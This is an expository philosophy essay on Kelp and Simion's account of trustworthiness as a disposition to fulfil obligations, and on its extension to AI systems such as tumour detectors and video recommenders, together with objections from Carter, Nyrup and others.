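# Kelp and Simion's account of trustworthiness and its application to AI

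## The trustworthy babysitter: trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil obligations

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone trustworthy. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, hold that to be trustworthy is to have a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They published this account as "What Is Trustworthiness?" in the journal *Noûs* in 2023. The same year, they extended it to machines in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp 2023), where they argue that an AI system can be trustworthy without goodwill or good character.

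The account starts from the difference between trustworthiness and reliability. To rely on something is to depend on it to behave in a certain way, whether or not it ought to. Someone who goes out without a coat relies on the weather to stay warm, and someone who sits down relies on the chair to hold. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from Katherine Hawley, and most of the argument is about what that factor is. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person trusted, but if trust is more than reliance, then trustworthiness should also be more than reliability.

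Kelp and Simion illustrate the gap between reliability and trustworthiness with Ann, who buys her coffee at the same local shop every morning. Choi quotes the passage in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, a commentary on their work. The owner can rely on Ann and might even order beans with her in mind, but Ann has no obligation to buy her coffee there. If she goes elsewhere one morning, the owner may be disappointed but has no right to feel betrayed. For Kelp and Simion, the question of trustworthiness doesn't arise here, so Ann is a reliable customer but neither a trustworthy nor an untrustworthy one.

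### Goodwill, virtue and commitment

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a trustworthy person has some disposition. According to Carter's *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the theories differ over which one.

Annette Baier's classic answer is that a trustworthy person is reliable because of goodwill towards the person who trusts them. Her lectures, *Trust*, made belief in the other person's "goodwill and competence" a component of trust itself. Goodwill here means caring about someone's interests because they are that person's interests. A case from Kelsall's *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (2022) shows the view's appeal, although Kelsall ends up rejecting the demand for a motive. John tells Charlie a secret, and Charlie promises to keep it. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected and Charlie wants his favour. Otherwise, Charlie would talk.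 It seems wrong to call Charlie trustworthy, and Baier can explain why. Her account has more trouble with strangers, since people trust an unknown driver to stop at a red light without supposing that the driver wishes them well.

Nancy Potter instead treats full trustworthiness as a virtue on Aristotle's model, a disposition to take care of what others entrust to one, neither too little nor too much, and in a way that fits the relationship and one's other virtues, such as justice. This helps explain why some people are dependable with everybody and not just with their friends. Karen Jones objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that two people sometimes count on a third for incompatible things, so the third has to be untrustworthy to one of them. But if trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nothing can require a person to show a vice. Potter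 could answer that letting someone down in one relationship doesn't make a person untrustworthy in the full sense.

Katherine Hawley drops the demand for a motive. On her commitment account, to be trustworthy is to avoid unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution in making commitments as well as diligence in keeping them. These commitments can be implicit, unwelcome, or part of a job. One of her cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts, is similar to Ann's coffee. A colleague who misjudges quantities brings too much lunch every day, and somebody else eats the leftovers. That person merely relies on the colleague, who has made no commitment. If the two start planning their lunches together, the reliance begins to look like trust.

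Someone could avoid unfulfilled commitments by never making any, but would they be a trustworthy friend? Hawley replies that friendship and work bring "meta-commitments", or commitments to take on further commitments.

Kelp and Simion agree with Hawley about motives, but they define trustworthiness in terms of obligations, where she uses commitments. The change matters because people have many obligations that they never took on. A friend who promises nothing still has the obligations of a friend, and the obligation account can include these directly, without first explaining them as commitments.

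### Trustworthiness to φ

The account begins with trustworthiness to do a single task. "Ann trusts George" attributes a broad attitude to Ann, whereas "Ann trusts George to do the dishes" implies very little about whether she trusts him with anything else. Trustworthiness can likewise be broad or limited to one task. Philosophers use the Greek letter φ (phi) as a placeholder for any action, so trustworthiness to φ is trustworthiness in one respect, such as doing the dishes or picking up the children from school.

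Kelp and Simion define a person as maximally trustworthy to φ if and only if their disposition to fulfil their obligations to φ is as strong as possible. Hardly anyone reaches this maximum, so Kelp and Simion also define degrees of trustworthiness. The closer someone comes to the maximum, the more trustworthy they are to φ.

What makes a disposition strong? Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, tie strength to probability. A disposition is stronger the more probable it is that the person acts when the obligation is present and conditions are suitable. The simplest way to write this is

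strength = P(S does φ | S has an obligation to φ, and conditions are suitable)

with 1 as the maximum and 1 minus the strength as the distance from it. (Kelp and Simion don't commit themselves to a particular formula. They need only the ordering.)

Kelp and Simion use the example of two people washing up. George generally does the dishes when he ought to, but he may fail when the Eurovision final is on or when he has nearly finished a book. Ann may also fail during Eurovision, but she does the dishes even when she has nearly finished a book. Her disposition fails in fewer circumstances, so she is more trustworthy when it comes to the dishes.

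The formula's first condition excludes Ann's coffee, because without an obligation there is nothing for a disposition to fulfil. Simion and Willard-Kyle accept that nobody can be trustworthy to φ, except trivially, without an obligation to φ. The second condition prevents bad luck from counting against someone's trustworthiness. If Sally makes it to lunch as promised ten times out of ten, and another person makes it nine times but misses once because of a sudden lockdown in their neighbourhood, the two are equally trustworthy although their records differ. George, on the other hand, has a perfect record of looking after a neighbour's dog, but his disposition is poor, because he does it only thanks to his parents' great efforts to see that he does. A track record is therefore evidence of trustworthiness, sometimes very good evidence, but the account identifies trustworthiness with the underlying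 disposition.

People often say that somebody is trustworthy when it comes to the dishes, without mentioning degrees. According to Kelp and Simion, the context of the conversation sets a threshold, and the remark is true if the person's degree of trustworthiness passes it. The threshold is high if George and Ann wash dishes for a living in a restaurant, and much lower if they are somebody's teenage children.

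### The whole babysitter

People also call one another trustworthy without naming a task. This is trustworthiness simpliciter, or overall trustworthiness, which Simion and Kelp define in terms of trustworthiness for particular tasks. "S is trustworthy" is true in a context when S is close enough to maximally trustworthy for every task φ that matters in that context.

Context first determines which obligations count (breadth), and then how strong the disposition to fulfil each of them must be (depth). How it determines breadth depends on the form of the sentence.

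In an attributive ascription, such as "George is a trustworthy babysitter", the speaker calls someone a trustworthy member of a kind. The kind determines a domain, which gives an initial list of φs, such as watching the children and feeding them. The speakers' practical interests then change the list. "Ann is a trustworthy physician" may pick out different duties when her patients say it than when hospital managers do. A predicative ascription, such as "George is trustworthy", names no kind, so the φs depend entirely on the speakers' interests. If the parents are wondering whether to give George a key to the house, the relevant φs might be locking up and keeping quiet about what he sees there, and his cooking won't matter.

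Suppose, using invented figures, that George's disposition to watch the children when he ought to has a strength of 0.99, his disposition to feed them 0.95, and his disposition to collect them from school on time only 0.80, because he loses track of time. Two couples are discussing him. One wants a babysitter for Saturday evenings at home, and the other wants one for weekday afternoons, starting with the school pickup.

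| Obligation | George's strength | Threshold, Saturday evenings | Threshold, weekday afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the children | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Feed them | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Collect them from school | 0.80 | does not count | 0.95 |

The first couple's remark that George is a trustworthy babysitter is true, since he passes both thresholds that matter to them. The same words are false when the second couple use them, because his 0.80 falls short of their 0.95. George hasn't changed between the two conversations, and the couples aren't contradicting each other. His excellent watching can't make up for his shortfall at the school gate, because the rule requires him to pass on every φ that counts.

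Breadth made the difference in that case, but a change in depth alone can also change the result. If the first couple's younger child had a severe nut allergy, they might raise the threshold for feeding to 0.99. George would then fall short, even though the list of obligations is the same.

Simion and Kelp also allow that people can be trustworthy in different ways. A context may supply several acceptable sets of φs, and someone who passes on every φ in any one set counts as trustworthy. Perhaps the second couple would be just as happy with a sitter who meets the children off the school bus. If George's strength at that is 0.97, against the same threshold of 0.95, he counts as a trustworthy babysitter after all.

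This flexibility fits the way people talk, but it makes the account hard to test against ordinary judgements. When the account gives an awkward verdict, a defender can often say that the context had picked out different obligations or a different threshold. Claims about degrees of trustworthiness to φ are less flexible, because they depend on the person's dispositions and obligations, which the conversation can't alter.

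### Bad motives and good extras

An Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Simion co-wrote contains a reply to a case similar to that of Charlie, who keeps secrets for the sake of John's connections. In the article's case, a sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. On the obligation account he has at least two obligations, to treat his employees well and not to be sexist, and he is disposed to fulfil only the first. So he is trustworthy when it comes to treating them well, but not when it comes to treating them well for the right reason. Obligations to act for the right reasons also matter to whether someone is trustworthy overall. For example, a philosophy professor's department expects her to teach, do research, answer emails and help students with essays, and plausibly some of her obligations are to do these things for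 the right reasons.

Charlie would likewise be trustworthy to keep the secret, at least while John stays rich, but not a trustworthy friend, if friends owe each other some real concern. This seems a fair description of him, but it depends on there being obligations to act from certain motives. A philosopher who thinks that duties cover only what people do will not accept such obligations, and will still find Charlie a problem.

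Choi raises a different difficulty, about people who do more than they have to. Two people may have equally strong dispositions to fulfil their obligations, while one of them also tends to do good things that nobody could demand. That person seems more trustworthy, but on this account the two are equally trustworthy.

In *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) respond that on many theories of supererogation (good acts beyond duty), people do have an obligation to perform the act, but either others may not enforce it or people have an excuse for not complying. On those theories, the more generous person fulfils more obligations. Kelp and Simion are right that this sort of view is the common one, but that doesn't show that it is correct.

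Kelp and Simion's other, more interesting answer is that some apparent extras are already obligations. If two nurseries have identical records but one gives each child a sticker at the end of the week, a parent may reasonably prefer that one, but it doesn't seem any more trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, it would seem more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion explain this by saying that moral and social norms, over and above the law, already require nurseries to feed children healthily.

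The sticker case shows that some extras don't change trustworthiness. The fruit case is less convincing. If the only evidence of a hidden obligation is that the nursery seems more trustworthy, then the account can accommodate any example Choi offers, and the explanation is circular. Kelp and Simion need an independent reason to think the norm exists. They probably have one for healthy meals, but it isn't obvious that they always will.

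### Where obligations come from

The definitions don't require the obligations to be respectable. Simion and Willard-Kyle give the example of a professional thief who could be maximally trustworthy in fulfilling contracts for illicit goods, and who for that reason is not trustworthy simpliciter.

The thief example also helps with another of Kelsall's cases, which seems to count against any account without a motive condition. Count Dracula's servant Renfield obeys out of fear and a desire for immortality, and nothing could make him waver. Van Helsing is a true friend to Mina and Jonathan Harker, but he might abandon them under extreme and unlikely pressure. If all that matters is how firmly someone sticks to a task, Renfield is more trustworthy than Van Helsing. On the obligation account, the first question is whether Renfield owes Dracula anything. If he doesn't, his obedience is perfectly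 reliable but, like Ann's coffee, has nothing to do with trustworthiness. If he does, he is trustworthy towards Dracula in the way the thief is, but it doesn't follow that he is a trustworthy person.

The general account covers obligations from any source. George has some because he made a promise to the parents, some because of the law, and some because anyone in charge of small children would have them. The definitions also don't mention a mind, and Simion and Willard-Kyle conclude that anything subject to norms that create obligations can be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion hold that artefacts, which make no promises, have obligations that come from their functions.

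## The tumour-detecting AI: how functions give a machine obligations

Simion and Kelp's main example is an imaginary AI that diagnoses cancer. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions real systems of this type, medical "classifiers" that diagnose diseases from X-ray images or MRI data. The imaginary AI does exactly what its designers planned, but they planned it badly, so it can't recognise the simplest and most common tumours. Simion and Kelp want a theory that explains why it seems less trustworthy than an ordinary diagnostic AI, even though it works as designed.

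Goodwill and good character don't help here, because presumably neither AI has any. Simion and Kelp add that it makes sense to ask whether a manufacturing robot or a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer could be yes or no even if such machines have no will or character. They also quote Simon Blackburn's remark that people often trust without knowing much about the other party's psychology, as long as it has traits good enough for the job. The remark is fairly weak support, since not knowing a stranger's motives is different from knowing that a machine has none. Hawley's commitment account doesn't require any particular motives, so it looks more promising for machines, and Simion and Kelp spend more effort on it.

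### Can a machine have commitments?

An AI doesn't literally commit itself to anything. Simion and Kelp suggest on Hawley's behalf that it could get commitments from its design. A cancer diagnostic AI would be "committed" to identifying tumours in the ways its designers intended, and it would have to fulfil these commitments to be trustworthy.

The badly designed AI fulfils all of its commitments. Its designers did not design it to recognise simple tumours, so it has no commitment to recognise them and counts as just as trustworthy as an AI that can. Simion and Kelp then suppose that the designers included a line that makes the program crash whenever it meets a simple tumour. Each crash fulfils a commitment, but the AI is clearly not as trustworthy as one without that line.

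Hawley explains cases where people should have made a commitment but didn't by saying that their jobs and friendships bring meta-commitments. Similarly, the AI would have a meta-commitment, as a member of the kind "cancer diagnostic AI", that its design should cover simple tumours. Simion and Kelp object that this commitment has no source, because nobody has drawn up a design plan for cancer diagnostic AIs in general, only for particular machines and models.

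Their last case is a self-driving car that takes on no commitments, perhaps by design. When a passenger tells it to go to City Hall, it doesn't accept the trip. On Hawley's account, avoiding commitments is one way to avoid unfulfilled ones, and this car has none. Simion and Kelp think it plainly isn't trustworthy, or is at least less trustworthy than a car that accepts destinations and sometimes fails to reach them.

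The car is probably the weakest of these cases against Hawley. A car that never starts is useless, but it doesn't leave anyone stranded, as a car that breaks down on the motorway does. Most people would still rather own the car that sometimes strands them, but as Kelp and Simion say about the nursery that gives out stickers, a reason to prefer something isn't always a reason to call it more trustworthy.

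The objection about kinds can also be challenged. Nobody has drawn up a design plan for friendship either, yet Hawley thinks that friends have meta-commitments. If shared expectations about a role can produce commitments in people, then shared expectations about diagnostic AIs might do the same for machines. Simion and Kelp rule this out only because they assume that an AI's commitments come from its design, which was their suggestion and not Hawley's. But a commitment that comes from other people's expectations, without the AI doing anything to take it on, looks very much like an obligation, which is a problem for this reply.

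A defender might do better to attribute the commitments to people. A company that sells a product as a cancer diagnostic AI has arguably committed itself to the product finding common tumours, whatever its engineers wrote in the design, and the crash line would break that commitment too. This handles both tumour cases, but it gives up on the AI's own trustworthiness, because the unfulfilled commitment is the company's. That is acceptable to anyone who thinks machines can only be reliable or unreliable. Simion and Kelp think an AI can itself be trustworthy, so they need some fact about the machine that explains why it ought to recognise simple tumours.

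### Hearts and knives

Kelp and Simion ground the AI's obligations in its function. Hearts, washing machines and social practices can all malfunction, so there is a way each ought to work.

The heart has an etiological function, which is a function that comes from its history. Hearts benefited our ancestors by pumping blood, and this helps to explain why we still have hearts. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function, although nobody had to intend it. Simion and Kelp treat the practice of telling people things in the same way. It has benefited hearers by giving them knowledge, which helps to explain why the practice continues, and it malfunctions when speakers say things they don't know.

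An etiological function sets a standard for how a thing works as well as for what it achieves. In the case of the heart, Kelp and Simion distinguish function fulfilment (pumping blood), normal functioning (beating at a certain rate, the way of working that reliably leads to pumping) and normal conditions (being connected to arteries and veins in the right way). A heart ought to beat at that rate, and when it does so in normal conditions, it ought to pump blood. A heart that beats at an abnormal rate therefore malfunctions, even if it still pumps enough blood for the moment. A healthy heart removed for a transplant pumps no blood, but this isn't a malfunction, since the heart isn't in normal conditions.

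The diagnostic AI fulfils its function when it identifies tumours, and it functions normally when it processes information in a way that reliably leads to that. Normal conditions might include sharp images of the right part of the body. An AI that misses a tumour because the technician scanned the wrong organ hasn't breached any norm, just as a lockdown excuses someone for missing a lunch appointment.

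Artefacts start out with a design function, which comes from the designer's intentions and doesn't depend on a history of success. Simion and Kelp mention the Museum of Failed Inventions, whose exhibits have design functions but never succeeded. Successful artefacts also acquire an etiological function. A knife has the design function of cutting because its designer intended it to cut. It also has the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, this was useful to people, and that usefulness helps explain why knives still exist.

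Each function has its own standard of proper functioning. A knife meets the design standard if it works in the way its designer intended. It meets the etiological standard if it works in a way that reliably leads to cutting in normal conditions. A good knife meets both, but a designer who knew nothing about steel could produce a knife that works exactly as intended and doesn't cut.

Simion and Kelp therefore define an AI as maximally trustworthy to φ if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the obligations to φ that come from its functional norms. Those norms can come from its design, its history or both, and where they conflict, the historical (etiological) norms override the design norms. Degrees and thresholds work as they do for George and Ann. The definition doesn't require a will or a character, so it applies to AIs whether or not they have them.

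Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary diagnostic AI recognises simple tumours with a probability of 0.97 and rare ones with a probability of 0.85. The badly designed AI recognises rare tumours with a probability of 0.95 but never recognises simple ones. If obligations came only from design, the badly designed AI's only relevant obligation would be to recognise rare tumours, and it would do this more reliably than the ordinary AI. But cancer diagnostic AIs continue to exist because they recognise tumours, including simple ones. The badly designed AI therefore has an obligation to recognise simple tumours that its design doesn't mention, and its disposition to fulfil that obligation has a strength of zero. If both kinds of tumour matter to the hospital, the ordinary AI counts as trustworthy at any threshold up to 0.85, while the badly designed one can't pass any threshold.

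### Should history override design?

This result depends on the override rule. Simion and Kelp argue that, for anything with a function, fulfilling that function reliably comes first, and that only proper etiological functioning ensures this. By definition, something that meets the etiological standard works in the way that reliably fulfils its function, whereas something badly designed can work as designed and achieve nothing. They also observe that when people discover a more reliable way for an artefact to do its job, later designs tend to adopt it.

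The argument works well when the designer's aim matches the etiological function and only the method is in dispute. The designer who knew nothing about steel wanted her knife to cut, so even she has a reason to prefer the etiological standard. The argument is less convincing when the designer wanted something else. A stage knife has a blade that slides into the handle, so that actors can safely pretend to stab each other. Knives have survived because they cut, but a stage knife isn't a malfunctioning knife. Appealing to reliable function fulfilment can't settle this case, because the question is which function the thing ought to fulfil. The observation about later designs doesn't help either, since later stage knives won't cut any better.

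Stage knives do seem to be a type of their own, with a history of not hurting actors, but this reply makes a great deal depend on how we sort artefacts into types. Suppose a company builds an AI to flag only the tumours that radiologists tend to overlook, and deliberately leaves out the simple ones to reduce false alarms. It is badly untrustworthy as a cancer diagnostic AI, but may be excellent as a second reader that works alongside a radiologist. Simion and Kelp give no rule for choosing the type, and any plausible rule would probably rely heavily on the designer's intentions, which the override rule was meant to outrank.

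New kinds of system raise a more serious difficulty. The first cancer diagnostic AI had no history as a cancer diagnostic AI, so it had no etiological function of that type, and only its design norms applied to it. If this first AI was the badly designed one, it met all its obligations and was perfectly trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's definition. They criticised the commitment account for having the same implication.

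Kelp and Simion could assign the first AI to an older type, such as diagnostic tests, which have existed long enough to have an etiological function. This probably works for tumour detection but is less promising for a machine that does something no earlier device did.

Training might also supply a history of selection, one that is over before anyone uses the system. Developers typically train a classifier on labelled images, repeatedly adjusting it to make fewer mistakes. But training selects only for what the developers measure, so if the images included no simple tumours, this history gives the AI no obligation to find them. Simion and Kelp's definition also requires benefits that help to explain why the type still exists, and a system that nobody has used yet has hardly had time to provide any.

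The simplest repair is to read the design function more broadly. The designers of the bad AI presumably intended it to find tumours, and their design plan was a mistaken idea of how to do that. If the obligation comes from the goal and not from the plan, the first diagnostic AI ought to find simple tumours whether or not it has a history. But Hawley's defender can make the same repair. If an AI's commitments come from its designers' goal, the bad AI is committed to finding tumours, including simple ones, and the case of bad design no longer counts against the commitment account. The crash line might still count against it if the designers put it there as sabotage, but in a new kind of system it would be just as much of a problem for Simion and Kelp.

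The functions of a general-purpose system are harder to identify. Choi imagines an artificial general intelligence, a system that can carry out many different kinds of task, which acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings. Choi stipulates that these new functions are neither design functions nor etiological ones, so on Kelp and Simion's account the system has no obligation to fulfil them, however much good they do. A similar problem may already arise when a patient asks a chatbot about a scan. If its makers built it to answer questions in general, it isn't obvious whether reading scans is one of its functions, and until someone settles that, nobody can use the account to decide whether to trust it with the scan.

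### Why safe, fair and explainable?

Governments and companies have mostly approached trustworthy AI by listing desirable properties. Simion and Kelp note that an expert group set up by the European Commission has published an assessment list with seven requirements, including safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and concern for the system's effects on society and the environment. IBM, Microsoft and Ericsson have their own frameworks. Kara describes the EU's ethics guidelines and the risk framework of NIST, a US standards agency, as attempts to make trustworthiness measurable.

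Simion and Kelp object that such lists come without a rationale for including, say, explainability but not transparency, or the other way round. A list that fits every familiar case may still fail in an unfamiliar one, and then people will rely on an AI they shouldn't, or distrust one that deserves their trust. The lists also don't distinguish trustworthiness from reliability, so an AI might meet every criterion and be reliable without being trustworthy.

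Kelp and Simion propose that a property belongs on the list for a particular AI when the AI's functions require it, so different AIs will have different lists. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) contains the similar claim that AI systems don't all need the same degree of accuracy, fairness or explainability to function as intended. In that paper, a system's "trustworthiness profile" is the collection of "contracts" that set out its requirements. One advantage of contracts over etiological functions is that people can write them for a system that has no history.

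The functional rationale explains reasonably well why AIs should be safe, at least for tumour detectors, since hospitals would presumably stop using one that harmed patients. It supports a fairness requirement less well. Simion and Kelp say that AIs should be just and beneficent "insofar as" this amounts to working in the way that helps to explain their continued existence. If an unfair system survives because it makes money for its owner, its function doesn't seem to require fairness. This is part of a wider problem about harmful functions. Policymakers will reasonably want fairness on the list anyway. They could add that a checklist is meant to guide developers and auditors, and that it can do so without a theory behind it.

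### Explaining a refusal and explaining a diagnosis

Simion and Kelp develop their proposal in most detail for explainability. Many AI systems are opaque, or "black boxes", and Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why they produce certain outputs. Simion and Kelp think that an AI that scores creditworthiness plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why to improve their score. By contrast, much of a diagnostic AI's working needn't be very explainable to patients. The function of an explanation is to produce understanding, and laypeople can gain little or no understanding of complicated diagnostics, however much explanation they receive.

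Simion and Kelp attribute this difference to the way of functioning that has kept each type of AI in existence. That is doubtful for credit scoring. Lenders presumably keep paying for these systems because they predict who will repay, and an opaque system might do that just as well. Rejected applicants do have a good claim to an explanation, but it seems to be against the lender, on grounds of fairness or law. Simion and Kelp could reply that where the law makes lenders give reasons, only scoring systems that can supply them will survive, so explainability becomes part of why the type persists. But then the AI would have no obligation to explain where there was no such law, even though applicants there would need the reasons just as much.

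The medical half of the contrast is stronger, although it covers only patients. A doctor can understand much more than a patient can, and has to decide whether to follow the AI's recommendation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, which reports on a panel with Finale Doshi-Velez and Boris Babic, suggests that doctors and patients often want to know that the model has been adequately tested and behaves reliably, which may matter more to them than an explanation. Adequate testing and reliable behaviour would justify relying on the model's decisions without explaining them.

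Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. He defends it against Fan, who holds that opacity disqualifies such systems. *Trust, Explainability and AI* argues that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but that those kinds aren't appropriate for AI. Simion and Kelp don't need a general answer, because on their account whether an AI needs to be explainable depends on its function.

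Simion has since returned to the subject with Chris Willard-Kyle in "Trusting AI: Explainability vs. Trustworthiness", a chapter of *Communicating with AI* (2026), edited by Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken. The title contrasts the two properties, and the 2023 paper already implies that an AI can be trustworthy without being explainable to the people it serves. In *Publications*, Simion also lists a forthcoming book with Kelp, *Knowledge and Artificial Intelligence*, which covers individual and social epistemology (roughly, how people gain knowledge by themselves and from others).

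Even where an AI has no obligation to be explainable, explanations may help people find out whether it is trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, link explainability to the justification for taking an AI to be trustworthy, and so to the need to monitor it during use. Their main example is medical AI. This fits the obligation account well, because a good record can hide a poor disposition, as George's record with the neighbour's dog did. Imagine a skin cancer detector that has learned to look for the ruler that doctors at one hospital place beside suspicious growths. It might find 96 tumours in 100 with the rulers but only 60 without them. Its disposition to recognise tumours is much weaker than its record suggests, and an explanation that pointed to the ruler would reveal this before another hospital bought it.

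## The video recommender: a system that does its job and causes harm

Unlike the badly designed tumour detector, which fails at the job that keeps such systems in use, a video recommender can do its job very well and cause harm by doing it. J. Adam Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, takes YouTube's recommender as his main example. He says YouTube optimised the system to keep people watching, because this brings in more advertising revenue. It therefore recommends the video most likely to keep someone on the site, even if another matches their interests better. Carter cites a 2020 paper he co-wrote that links this feature to the site's tendency to recommend conspiracy videos out of proportion to what viewers had searched for.

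Carter was describing YouTube in early 2023, and the company may well rank videos differently now. This doesn't affect his argument much, since he could have used an imaginary recommender, just as Simion and Kelp use an imaginary tumour detector.

### Carter's dilemma

Carter thinks the account gets tumour detectors right, but only because their function is representational, meaning that their job is to represent the world accurately, which they do by labelling images correctly. Systems with practical functions succeed by bringing about some result. Philosophers often explain the difference with an example adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The shopper's list has a practical function, so if the list and the basket don't match, the mistake is in the basket, whereas the detective's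 list has a representational function, so any mismatch is a mistake in the list.

Carter also counts FaceNet, which identifies faces in photographs, as a representational system, but he thinks such systems are unusual. DeepMind trained AlphaCode to solve programming problems, and Carter thinks its success is measured by usefulness, not accuracy. He says similarly that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT, as it was in early 2023, for fluent conversation, and that fluency took priority when it conflicted with accuracy. A DeepMind agent that acts in a simulated 3-D world is a mixed case, because it has to recognise people's behaviour (representational) and move objects around (practical).

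His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On Simion and Kelp's account, an AI is maximally trustworthy if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations.
2. Either all of an AI's functions give it obligations that matter to its trustworthiness, or only its representational functions do.
3. If all of them do, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy so long as it is as good as possible at keeping people watching, even if it spreads conspiracy theories.
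4. But the recommender is a paradigm of untrustworthy AI.
5. If only representational functions do, then AlphaCode, ChatGPT and most other AI systems can't meet the conditions for trustworthiness.
6. But AlphaCode, at least, doesn't seem to belong in the same class as the recommender.
7. So the account goes wrong either way.

Carter thinks it is more plausible for Simion and Kelp to count only representational functions. They agree with him that people should be able to call AlphaCode trustworthy, so they count every function instead, and they defend what this implies about the recommender.

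### Functions that work against people

Rune Nyrup adds the examples of TikTok, YouTube and Amazon recommenders in a July 2023 contribution to the journal's *Article Symposium* on the paper. These systems exist because they increase engagement and sales, so for Nyrup, increasing engagement and sales is both their design function and their etiological function. They may do this by encouraging compulsive viewing, provoking anger, or leading people towards increasingly extreme material.

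His other case is credit scoring. Lenders use credit-scoring models to reduce defaults, so they care about overall accuracy, but a model can be very accurate overall while doing badly on a small group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 9,500 of a lender's 10,000 applicants belong to a majority and 500 to a minority. One model predicts correctly for 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority, which makes 9,375 correct predictions. Another predicts correctly for 93% of each group, which makes 9,300. A lender that looks only at the total will choose the first model, although it is wrong about 30% of the minority applicants. If such models stay in use because of their overall accuracy, the first one also counts as more trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account.

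Credit scoring is a predictive and therefore representational job, so Carter's proposed restriction wouldn't exclude this case. That seems a good reason for Kelp and Simion to have rejected the restriction, although they don't mention this reason.

Nyrup considers two ways to argue that avoiding such harms is one of a system's functions. One is that some designers want their recommenders not to polarise people, which would make avoiding polarisation a design function. But suppose one company builds a recommender to avoid polarisation, and it reduces polarisation only slightly, while another company builds one purely for engagement. The first recommender falls short of one of its functions and the second fulfils all of its own, so Kelp and Simion's account wrongly implies that the second is more trustworthy.

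The rule that etiological norms override design norms makes the problem worse, although Nyrup doesn't say so. If recommenders persist because they keep people watching, then by that rule a company that gives up some watching time for accuracy has built a malfunctioning recommender. To avoid this conclusion, Simion and Kelp would have to say that the company had built a new type of system, as they might say about the stage knife.

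The other way is to say that avoiding bias is an etiological function, because people prefer unbiased and non-polarising systems and this preference helps to explain why those systems survive. Nyrup doubts that the history supports this. He also thinks the argument is circular, because a theory of trustworthiness should explain which systems deserve trust, and it can't do so by pointing to whatever makes people trust them. A system might survive because it convinces its users that it is unbiased when it isn't.

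Nyrup thinks Simion and Kelp go wrong by generalising from simple tools. The person who has to trust a knife is usually its user, and knives have stayed in use because they are useful to their users. But many AI systems stay in use because they serve someone other than the people who have to trust them.

### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion reply that their account primarily concerns trustworthiness to φ, where φ is something the AI has the function of doing. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. It isn't trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing the morally right thing, because it has no function, and therefore no obligation, to do either.

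Kelp and Simion admit that the recommender as a whole might fulfil all its obligations, which would seem to make it maximally trustworthy simpliciter. They answer that we would naturally assess an attributive ascription, like "George is a trustworthy babysitter", and that such ascriptions can be true of terrible people. If a kingpin orders a killing, a gang member's disposition to carry it out swiftly counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member, even though the killing is abhorrent.

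Kelp and Simion add that moral norms govern what people do with the recommender. If it promotes conspiracy theories, that is a reason to modify it, or to use it "with caution or perhaps not at all". But they don't think this affects how trustworthy the recommender is.

The gang member illustrates how attributive ascriptions work, but he serves less well as a comparison with the recommender because he has obligations outside the gang, including an obligation not to kill people. He can therefore be a trustworthy gang member without being trustworthy, as Simion and Willard-Kyle say of their professional thief. The recommender has no role outside its job. If all its obligations come from its functions, it has no wider obligations to violate, and the account gives us no way to say what is wrong with it.

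It is also unclear what "trustworthy AI" would mean as an attributive ascription, because "AI" doesn't imply a rough list of duties the way "babysitter" and "gang member" do. Kelp and Simion could use narrower kinds, such as "recommender". But people who ask for trustworthy AI usually want to know whether they can safely let a system into their lives, and they can't learn that from how well it holds their attention.

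### Untrustworthy, or neither?

Kelp and Simion's claim that the recommender isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories is a very weak criticism, because a toaster isn't trustworthy at preventing them either, and for the same reason.

Like Ann, the regular coffee customer, the recommender should count as neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The formula for the strength of a disposition also supports this. If a system never has an obligation to φ, there are no cases over which to take the probability, so the result is undefined rather than zero. The badly designed tumour detector, by contrast, scores zero on simple tumours because it has the obligation and never fulfils it.

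Tallant (2025), in *Untrustworthiness*, argues that philosophers need this category of cases that are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, as well as an account of untrustworthiness itself. Kelp and Simion can welcome the distinction, since with it they can avoid calling toasters untrustworthy. But it doesn't help them against Carter, who thinks the recommender *is* untrustworthy. Someone who warns a friend about the recommender means more than that it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

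In *Virtues for AI*, a later comment on the dispute, Ohlhorst (2025) accepts part of each side's position. Ohlhorst thinks existing AI systems can be trustworthy at most within a particular domain, which is close to what Kelp and Simion say about the recommender. But a generally trustworthy AI would need what Ohlhorst calls relational virtues, excellent dispositions that contribute to a community's flourishing. A recommender that is excellent at holding attention might have none of these.

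### Just and beneficent AI

The reply also weakens one of the main attractions of the 2023 paper. Simion and Kelp offered their account as a rationale for the policy lists that describe trustworthy AI as safe, just, beneficent and so on. Although they hedged, a reader could reasonably have expected the account to explain why justice and beneficence belong on the list.

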